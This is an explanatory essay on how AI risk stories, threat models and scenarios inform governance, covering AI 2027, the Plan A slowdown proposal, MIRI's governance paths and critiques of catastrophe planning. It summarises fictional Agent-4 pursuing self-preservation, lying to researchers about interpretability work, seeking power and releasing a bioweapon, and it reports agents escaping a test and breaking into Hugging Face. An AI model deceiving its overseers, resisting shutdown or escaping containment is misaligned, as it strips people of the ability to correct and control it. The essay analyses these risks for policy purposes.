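# How AI risk stories should inform AI governance and planning over short and long horizons

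## What AI risk stories are and how planners use them

An AI risk story describes, step by step, how artificial intelligence leads to a particular harm. Some describe harm that people already suffer, such as when a criminal phones someone and uses a copy of a relative's voice to ask for money. Others describe events that may never happen, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. Governments, AI companies and researchers use both kinds when deciding which laws to write, which teams to fund and which emergencies to rehearse, but they disagree about how much weight to give them.

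A ministry with money for one new team could use it to handle complaints about AI fraud and discrimination, or to prepare for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. Even the complaints team seems to need a story about AI risk, because the recorded complaints undercount the harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center with a reported AI element, and losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. The FBI adds that investment scams of every kind cost victims over $8 billion, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some of those scams presumably used no AI, so the size of the undercount is hard to guess.

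Discrimination leaves less evidence. HR Reporter's *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook* reports that Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40 with anxiety and depression, received only rejections, one within 55 minutes. He blames the AI screening tools of the software firm Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims under California anti-discrimination law and federal disability protections. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

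Officials have to budget for next year's work using complaint files from last year. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints to the FBI's centre in 2025 and about 4% of the losses. These figures don't establish a trend, because the bureau's tables for victims over 60 mark the AI category as not captured in 2023 and 2024. So an official who argues that AI fraud will grow, and that a complaints team would reduce it, is telling a story in which tools get cheaper, criminals become more active and victims report in time.

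The emergency team relies more openly on a story. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They cite warning signs that researchers have found in advanced models, including deception and autonomous replication, but find no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Some governments have begun to plan anyway. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, according to a commentary in The Strategist, an Australian security-policy outlet.

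### Story, threat model, scenario and forecast

People who write about AI risk often use these four terms interchangeably. The differences matter because how a planner may use a text depends on which term describes it. Voice-cloning fraud can illustrate all four.

A risk story is a plain narrative. For example, criminals copy a young man's voice from a video he posted, call his grandmother, and beg in his voice for bail money, which she hands to a courier. Victims told the FBI they lost more than $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025.

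A threat model is a risk story stated as a claim that someone can examine. *Threat Models (AI)*, a glossary entry by Dougherty and Pfau on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The entry takes its fuller definition from *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a talk in which DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gave his own views. Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how the AI comes to exist, and a risk model, which describes how that AI then causes harm. In the grandmother's case, the development model is that firms release cheap tools that can copy a voice from a short recording. The risk model is that criminals find the recording and the phone number, she trusts her ear, and nobody checks before the money goes. Each of these steps can be true or false, and a ministry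 might intervene at each one.

Shah himself had larger harms in mind, and he defines the development model by how "AGI" arrives, a term he uses loosely for any powerful AI system. He shows what goes missing when a threat model has only one of its parts:

- One familiar story concerns a "utility maximiser", a machine that picks whatever plan scores highest on a fixed goal and so grabs power and resources. It has a risk model, and that is enough to suggest remedies, such as milder optimisation or a goal learned from human behaviour. With no account of how anyone would come to build such a machine, Shah can't say how likely it is.
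- Other researchers expect AGI to grow out of language models, or out of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Shah finds both routes plausible. Without an account of what then goes wrong, he has no remedies to offer.

Shah's own attempt has both parts. In it, developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, such as through a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. With a story this specific, people can work on remedies, such as training against examples of bad adaptation or adding a rule that returns the system to a safe default in unfamiliar conditions. Shah insists that both parts refer to the same kind of AI, because otherwise a planner can combine the dangers of one imagined AI with the likelihood of another.

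A threat model does not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team asked how misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend) would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. They treated whether such a catastrophe will happen as a separate question, so a ministry that read their answer as a prediction of catastrophe would be misreading it.

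A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used as an aid to thinking. For example, a scenario might describe a 2031 in which banks no longer accept a voice as proof of identity, and customers who cannot use an app must queue at a branch. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes forecasts as the outcomes their makers consider most likely, and scenarios as alternative pictures of the future with no likelihoods attached. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise presents five futures without assigning probabilities to them.

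A forecast is a statement that someone can later score. An invented example is "There is a 60% chance that the FBI will report more than $2 billion in AI-related losses for 2027," which someone could score using the bureau's report for that year.

Published work doesn't always follow these definitions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a "risk scenario" as an ordered chain from a single hazard to a concrete harm, including the barriers that might hold or fail along the way. That is much closer to a threat model than to the 2031 bank queue. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) repeat an older classification in which some scenarios are predictions, others explore what could happen, and others work out how to reach a target. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the group's best-known scenario,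 AI 2027, as a "descriptive forecast". It is safest to ignore the label and check whether the writer has committed to a likelihood.

### Three kinds of story

In the story of sudden catastrophe, developers build an AI more capable than any human, and its goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. It gathers resources and control because these help with almost any goal, and people fail to stop it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) takes its example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that campaigns on this danger and writes that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us".

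In the story of gradual loss of influence, people lose control with no single decisive moment. They hand over one decision after another because AI systems do the work well, until firms and public services depend on them. The DeepMind team describes a version where the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people rely on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers the gradual route more likely, with models gaining influence across social, economic and decision-making domains.

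Stories of recorded harm begin with a victim, such as the grandmother or the job applicant. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose members want technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and are willing to refuse harmful systems. These stories are best supported in their opening steps and tend to be weaker later, where the teller has to show how much of the harm AI caused and whether it will spread.

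### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The usual shorthand calls recorded harm "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the ways researchers used the two labels and found that they mix four separate dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the concern involve today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects arrive at once, or far into the future?
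- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the concern take in harms of every size, or only very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a matter of degree. The first two concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons a person might have for choosing one problem over another. These reasons can conflict because the largest imaginable harms are usually the ones people know least about, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict drives much of the disagreement between the camps.

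A concern can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have lasting, irreversible effects on inequality. The kind of screening software Mobley complains about already exists, so the concern is near-term in capability. If such software shut a group out of good jobs for twenty years, the loss of savings and careers would affect that group's children, so the impact would be long-term. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. It proposes mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later work, so it shows little more than that the combination of near-term capability and long-term impact is coherent.

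The labels also make people argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall an exchange from 2016 in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts said they did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable work on these risks is today.

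*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) objects to the term "near-term" because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and because the term can suggest that people who work on them are short-sighted. "Long-term" also goes out of date, since a concern that needed much more advanced AI in 2020 may now need only a current model. "Near or far?" is therefore a poor question for the ministry to ask about its two options. AI fraud involves capabilities and impacts close to those seen today, and it is fairly certain. A loss-of-control emergency is more extreme and much less certain, but it is not necessarily distant in time.

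### The jobs a story can do

Planners ask at least four different things of a story, and the qualities that suit it to one job can spoil it for another.

The ministry has to set priorities because its money and attention are limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes sorting risk situations by urgency and potential consequences. For example, an urgent danger with widespread effects that are hard to reverse calls for assessment before deployment, while one that builds up slowly calls for monitoring. To sort a story this way, a planner needs some idea of how soon the danger would arrive and how bad it would be. Before spending money on it, she also needs some idea of how likely it is. Even a well-made scenario doesn't include that information if its writers deliberately left out probabilities.

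A story used to test a policy only has to be plausible and difficult enough to show where the policy fails. The AI Futures Project tests legal liability for AI developers this way. In a story where two companies race each other and one may be losing control of its own system, the group finds that liability law hardly affects the outcome. It concedes that someone worried mainly about malicious use could tell a different story, in which the courts still function and liability law is effective. The result of such a test depends heavily on which story the tester picks, so a single story is weak grounds for rejecting a policy.

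To prepare for an emergency, planners need a story in which somebody has to make a decision at a particular moment. RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI" in which participants play a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and must recommend a response to a crisis. A story in which the AI wins before anyone notices is useless for this purpose because it leaves the players nothing to do. In the gradual story, no single day looks like an emergency, so planners have to set a trigger in advance, which is an observable condition that sets off a prepared action. The Institute for Security and Technology partly provides such triggers with a graded scale, on which Level 5 means that control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

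Planners also use risk stories to build public support. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, another Alignment Forum entry, by Dakara and Pfau, describes narratives of catastrophe that make abstract risks tangible. Much of this effect comes from detail. When Kieslich and colleagues asked members of the public and professionals to write scenarios about AI in the news, they told them to be specific and believable, and to include a setting, characters with motives and a plot. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, comes true about 35% of the time. Readers tend to find detailed stories more likely, because people overrate the likelihood of events they can easily picture, and the AI Futures Project warns that writers make this mistake about their own scenarios. The version of a story that best persuades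 legislators may therefore be the worst one to use for budgeting.

Planners and their critics hold four broad positions on how far AI risk stories should guide policy. Some would start from an imagined catastrophe and work backwards to what governments must have in place before it. Others reject catastrophe stories as a basis for planning and would focus on harms that people can already document. A third group would judge each policy by how it holds up across several futures, rather than rely on a single story. The last group would look for measures that reduce today's harms and would also help if one of the darker stories came true.

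## The case for planning backwards from a catastrophe

Some planners choose one catastrophe, describe in detail how it would happen, and work backwards to what governments would need to have ready before each step. The AI Futures Project, directed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both plan this way.

Advocates of planning backwards from a catastrophe think governments can't rely on their usual method of learning from mistakes when they regulate AI. A government that regulates voice cloning badly will see the fraud figures and can change the rules. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that this won't work for superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. A very capable AI that knows its goals differ from its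 developers' could hide the difference until nobody can stop it, so governments would see the failure only once it was irreversible.

Treaties take years to negotiate and inspection equipment takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is clear can choose only among options prepared earlier. Gaps are also easy to miss in a plan stated in general terms. For example, "agree on a slowdown with China" leaves out how either country would know that the other had slowed down.

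### AI 2027 and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their best guess at how AI would develop, sometimes month by month. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the first ending one period at a time, without choosing the outcome in advance.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AIs mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, its AIs speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February China steals it. By June, OpenBrain makes a year of progress every month. By September, it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, and making a year of progress every week.

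Agent-4 does not share OpenBrain's goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where the company could check it, so Agent-4 developed the goals of advancing AI research and avoiding being shut down. Researchers catch it lying about work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), apparently because that work could expose it. The news leaks, and company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to go back to a weaker model. Their evidence is frightening but speculative, their Chinese rival is about two months behind, and they would personally lose power by slowing down.

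In the "race" ending they carry on. The AI argues that competition with China is a reason to give it more responsibility, and the US government deploys it throughout the military and policymaking. It helps build a robot economy, and once there are enough robots it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the government pools the country's computing power, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The researchers succeed in building an obedient superintelligence, but it obeys a small committee of company and government officials, who now hold power over everyone else and happen to use it fairly well.

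A planner might learn most from *AI 2027*'s account of August 2027, the month before Agent-4 appears. White House officials do not ask until then what they would do if an AI went rogue, or how anyone would monitor an arms-control treaty. A small group takes on the rogue-AI question, but nobody is sure what a plan would look like, and they settle for an emergency shutdown system at data centres. Chinese approaches about a treaty produce no agreement.

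The dates were never firm. The group's forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, and Kokotajlo's median has since moved out to 2030 and back to about 2028. The case for planning backwards depends more on a plausible sequence of events than on the right year, though the year matters a good deal for drawing up a work schedule.

### Plan A

*AI 2027* described a disaster but did not recommend a way to avoid it. In July 2026, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommended one, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

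The group does not expect governments to do this. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the adoption of the plan is a recommendation, and what follows from it is a prediction. It is a conditional forecast, in other words: if two governments did this, here is what would probably happen. The group compares Plan A with four alternatives, which Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Lawfare, a US outlet on law and national security. From fastest to slowest, the five are:

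- **Plan D**, the default: American companies race at full speed.
- **Plan C**: the US slows down by a few months for safety, but keeps its lead over China, which he puts at about six months.
- **Plan B**: the US slows down a little and also holds China back by force or pressure, from strict export controls through cyber sabotage to military strikes.
- **Plan A**: the US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and AI keeps improving under shared supervision.
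- **Plan S**: governments shut frontier AI development down.

Much of Plan A concerns the control of AI chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Very few companies design AI chips and very few factories make them, so the two governments can control where new chips go. Existing chips mostly sit in enormous data centres, and sales records help trace the rest. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed sites that both countries audit.

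Companies would have to publish everything they do at sites that train new models. Sites that only serve customers would stay private, and limits on the bandwidth between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. AI would keep improving until about 2035, when it would match top human experts. Governments would then hold it there while researchers worked on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals people intend). Even this slowdown would be disorienting. By the mid-2030s in the story, only about 8% of Americans have paid work, and most people live partly on a dividend from AI.

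Alexander's reason for letting AI improve at all, despite the fear of superintelligence, is that agreements decay. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and the last US–Russian arms treaty expired in 2026. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of its chips, and the group calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous system will eventually no longer need a building that inspectors can see. The plan is therefore to use the time the deal provides, which is perhaps ten or twenty years.

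The group gave something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives he knows of. By August he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

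### MIRI's four paths

MIRI plans backwards from the same catastrophe and ends up closer to Plan S. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, drew a tree of four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and rated how much of each major danger every path carries:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
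| US National Project: Washington races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on much as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: rivals hold each other back by threatening attacks | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that a bad situation, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. The low risks in the top row apply only if governments have managed to set up a halt, and Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks.

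Barnett and Scher ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development on demand, rather than to halt development itself. They argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want it, since it would also help against terrorism and instability. To build it, officials would need to know which chips to monitor, how to enforce limits on them, and what to do in an emergency. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions of this kind across the four paths.

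MIRI has since taken a harder line. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, advises against merely keeping open the option of a later shutdown, because the situation may not get much clearer before it is too late. In a talk for FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties and the Montreal Protocol on ozone as precedents for such a treaty, but warns against concluding that it would be routine.

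Barnett and Scher reject the Light-Touch path partly because they have seen no credible story in which it stays stable. They expect governments to step in once AI becomes important enough to militaries and economies. Here they use stories to test a policy rather than to predict events. If nobody can write a believable account of the policy working, they take that as evidence against it.

### Scenario scrutiny

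The AI Futures Project has turned this into a procedure called scenario scrutiny. The writer starts with one policy and a story, beginning in the present, in which a government adopts that policy and the world is better for it. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country in the story would gain by cheating on a treaty, the writer must either have it cheat or explain why it doesn't. The writer then tries less convenient variations, such as one where alignment is much harder than expected or one where the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator. The writer revises the policy or the story and repeats the process.

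Some proposals fail almost at once. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may have no content beyond approval of democracy. "Beat China to AGI" is more specific but leaves out what to do after winning. The essayist Gwern asks whether the winner would spend the year before China caught up sabotaging Chinese data centres, selling China the technology, or just enjoying the economic growth.

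Job retraining fails later in the story. It has helped in earlier waves of automation, when displaced workers could move into new kinds of work that machines couldn't do. A writer describing a world with human-level AI has to say which jobs displaced workers move to, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it takes automated researchers to build robots for the manual ones.

The group uses the Agent-4 scene to test legal liability, its example of a policy that misses the main problem. A liability law from 2026 might have prevented some reckless public releases earlier, but it doesn't settle whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. This is presumably partly because courts impose liability after someone has been harmed, and a company that expects to lose either control or the race has little reason to think about lawsuits.

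The AI Futures Project accepts that this would be an unfair test of liability if its supporters claimed only that it solves part of the problem. For modest policies, it proposes a gentler test. The writer finds a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asks how likely that story is and how much the default story had to change to reach it.

A policy that survives the group's scenarios has met only a minimum standard. The group compares the scenarios to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A sound blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a client would be foolish to hire a firm that couldn't produce one.

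The procedure also helped the group find an error in its own plan. While drafting the story that became Plan A, the writers wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They report that this also changed which policies they considered urgent in real life.

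### Counting back from the deadline

That correction applies a lead-time rule. The latest safe date to start work is the date planners need the result, minus the time the work takes. If a 2029 agreement depends on verification tools that take three years to build, the work has to start by 2026. Planning backwards from a story about superintelligence in 2040 can therefore identify work that needs funding this year.

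The latest start date depends on how long verification takes to develop and when the agreement is needed, and both are uncertain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres "within a few years", given serious effort. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years, which would move the latest start to 2027 or 2028. The deadline could also come sooner. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. If the two countries needed their agreement by the middle of that year, a three-year programme should have started in mid-2025.

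Diplomacy may take longer than engineering. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate, and at that pace, talks on a treaty needed by 2029 would have had to begin in 2020. Diplomacy and engineering can proceed at the same time, so the slower one determines when planners need to start. Kokotajlo hopes for something quicker than a conventional treaty, modeled on the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated almost continuously despite deep distrust.

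Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, dispute the need for new tools. They propose that the US and China put human inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. American and Soviet inspectors counted warheads in much the same way. To the objection that inspectors would learn trade secrets, Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of them. If they are right, almost no engineering lead time is needed and political will becomes the main constraint. Their proposal suits Plan A's research sites especially well, since companies there would have to publish their work anyway. It is less clear that inspectors could replace monitoring devices at the sites that handle private customer data.

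Even so, the tools look like a reasonable hedge. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the tools would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. That money would buy little if governments never made a deal, but if they wanted one and lacked the tools, they would have to rely on inspectors alone or do without an agreement.

People less committed to Plan A have reached similar conclusions about timing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* questions whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm, but warns that its preferred way of doing so will be impossible without preparation now. The think tank IFP has drawn up a list of preparatory tasks for US agencies, including a verification consortium with industry, shared facilities for testing hardware, and one data centre that outsiders can fully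 verify. Choussat and Khoja recount that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools.

### What a detailed story costs

The AI Futures Project concedes that stories have several drawbacks. A story follows one path, so it can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of. "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" is awkward in a narrative. Readers may then argue over details that don't matter to the conclusion. Busy officials may not read the story, so they still need a short list of recommendations.

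A writer can also gain confidence by adding specific details while skipping the parts they are still confused about. The group relies on outside reviewers to catch this. Kokotajlo would also like opponents to try to break each plan, as armed forces do in war games. He cites a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they wrongly assumed the Americans didn't know the attack was coming.

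The group suspects that the biggest risk is anchoring, in which planners treat one story as the future and prepare only for it. Its remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting conditions. It deliberately moved the default date for automated AI research from 2027 in its first big scenario to 2030 in its second. Two big scenarios are still a small sample, and both depend on a race between the US and China.

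Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique a draft of Plan A, suggested removing the dates because readers fixate on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that critics would then complain that the plan had no dates. A better reason to keep them is that nobody can plan backwards from a deadline the story doesn't contain. Ngo's other complaint is harder to answer. Plan A mixes hopes with forecasts, so readers struggle to tell which parts to aim for and which are there for realism. Larsen points readers to a supplement that separates the two.

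### Objections to Plan A

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is near. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, doubts that it is close enough to justify such expensive measures, and the technologist Ramez Naam calls it a made-up threat. Mowshowitz disagrees with them about the technology, but he accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence isn't coming by 2040 should oppose Plan A, because it would impose real costs without real benefits. The story's detail can show that a plan is coherent if superintelligence is near, but the evidence that it is near has to come from elsewhere.

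Naam also sees government control of computing as a step towards authoritarian rule. Mowshowitz admits that the plan expands state power in dangerous ways, but thinks it is absurd to compare it with the worst governments in history, given what democracies imposed during Covid. Plan A's defenders add that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more, in one company or one president.

Alexander thinks China would sign a treaty, since it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. Some commentators believe that China would accept equality but never a treaty that locked in American superiority, while Washington would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz grants that the two sides may have little room for agreement, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until governments signed them. The United States may be harder to persuade than China. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly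 sympathetic review, predicts that the US government will dislike transparency rules that weaken its ability to dominate.

The most worrying objection is that if the deal collapses, the renewed race would start with far more computing power, because the world keeps building data centres during the slowdown. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more makes it about ten times faster. At the tenfold speed, a dangerous transition that would have taken a year might take five weeks. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's article, a defender of the plan puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at around 50%, compared with about 10% for a secret project reaching expert-level AI undetected.

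The group's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments would hold kill switches for them. In case somebody sabotages the switches, the US could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other side could quickly seize them. The owners would then destroy their chips rather than hand them over, and the world would return to roughly the computing power it had before the deal. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that researchers would also have learned more about alignment by then, so speed isn't the only thing that matters. That helps, but with even odds of collapse, the plan depends heavily on two hostile governments destroying their most valuable machines when it requires them to.

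Destroying the chips would not undo the publication of the research. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* prefers plans that governments could amend later, because they can't take back published methods. Another worries that people could use those methods to make existing open models dangerous. A third applies the dry-tinder argument to Plan S, which lets chip factories keep growing slowly. This participant suggests shrinking the factories instead, so that any later race would start with less chip-making capacity.

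Kokotajlo has conceded more to critics on politics than on anything else. In the story, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China, and he told Lawfare that he may regret this. Ngo thinks the constant talk of a race reinforces the idea that makes a slowdown seem impossible, even though a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo says Ngo may be right. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

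## The case against planning on catastrophe stories

Plan A's critics dispute its dates, politics and mechanisms. A broader objection is that governments should not base their plans on catastrophe stories at all, and the people who raise it agree on little else. Critical AI scholars want more regulation of systems already in use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for governments to manage it through ordinary policymaking. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and their allies in the Trump administration suspect AI companies of telling frightening stories to win rules that favor those companies.

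### Harms with a victim and a remedy

Critical AI scholars such as Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender study how AI adds to surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. They put these harms first because people can document them and act on them. When Mobley suspected Workday's software of bias, he could identify the company and sue it under existing laws. A ministry that strengthens those laws can check a few years later whether applicants fare better, but it can't check a policy against superintelligence this way.

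The remedies exist, but they don't work well yet. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that governments have focused on preventing AI incidents and neglected ways for victims to complain and obtain redress. They cite evidence that few incidents end in compensation, and that victims who are compensated usually rely on older laws, such as intellectual property law. If anything, this strengthens the scholars' case, since a government could fund better complaint procedures this year.

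DAIR also defends the option of not building a system at all, which planners seldom consider. In its research philosophy, published in 2022, DAIR argues that technology should follow the needs of communities instead of market demand. While the AI Futures Project asks how governments could reach superintelligence safely, DAIR would ask whether anyone should build it, and for whom.

Some critics add that stories of doom benefit the companies that tell them. According to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial and takes issue with it in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

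Later events fit the charge about investment better than the one about regulation. Years of warnings from Anthropic did not put investors off. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the company's stock-market debut in November 2026 was the biggest in history, though this doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money. Two weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. It is hard to see how that weakens the case for regulation. Critical scholars could still answer that his proposals would do nothing for someone like Mobley. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether catastrophe stories distract people from present harms.

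### The low-bar reply

Price's answer to *Nature*, which grew out of a preprint he wrote with Matthew Connolly, is the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room admits many healthy people with chest pain because missing a heart attack is worse than wasting a bed. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both places, the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be so bad that the burden falls on whoever wants to dismiss it.

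His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets warned that it was too dangerous to launch in freezing weather. NASA officials were appalled at the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven people aboard died. NASA's managers had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

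For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter standard. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at those odds, a threat to all eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. But Price doesn't say what counts as a "flight" in AI, and a one-in-10-million risk for each new model is a far looser standard than the same risk for the whole century.

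One objection is that anyone could demand anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price grants the point but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

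Those numbers are disputed. In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Price responds to doubts of this kind by arguing that planners always have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Price makes a good case that governments should investigate the danger, and that a science journal without the relevant expertise was wrong to dismiss it. His principle helps much less in choosing a policy, because it applies equally to a small chance that the remedy causes a disaster, such as a treaty that collapses and sets off a faster race or emergency powers that never lapse. The principle easily justifies precautions with few downsides, but a halt to AI development needs a stronger argument because its own risks must be judged by the same standard.

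### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a powerful but ordinary technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a new technology has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates these stages using law firms. Creating a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading firms everywhere to use that tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm only once people deploy it. Employers, courts and regulators therefore have many chances to intervene,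 even if the models themselves improve quickly.

In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which shares its name with a paper by the same writers, published some evidence of slow adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only about 12% in 2024. But the newsletter also reports that use of thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a simple product change removed at least one barrier to adoption.

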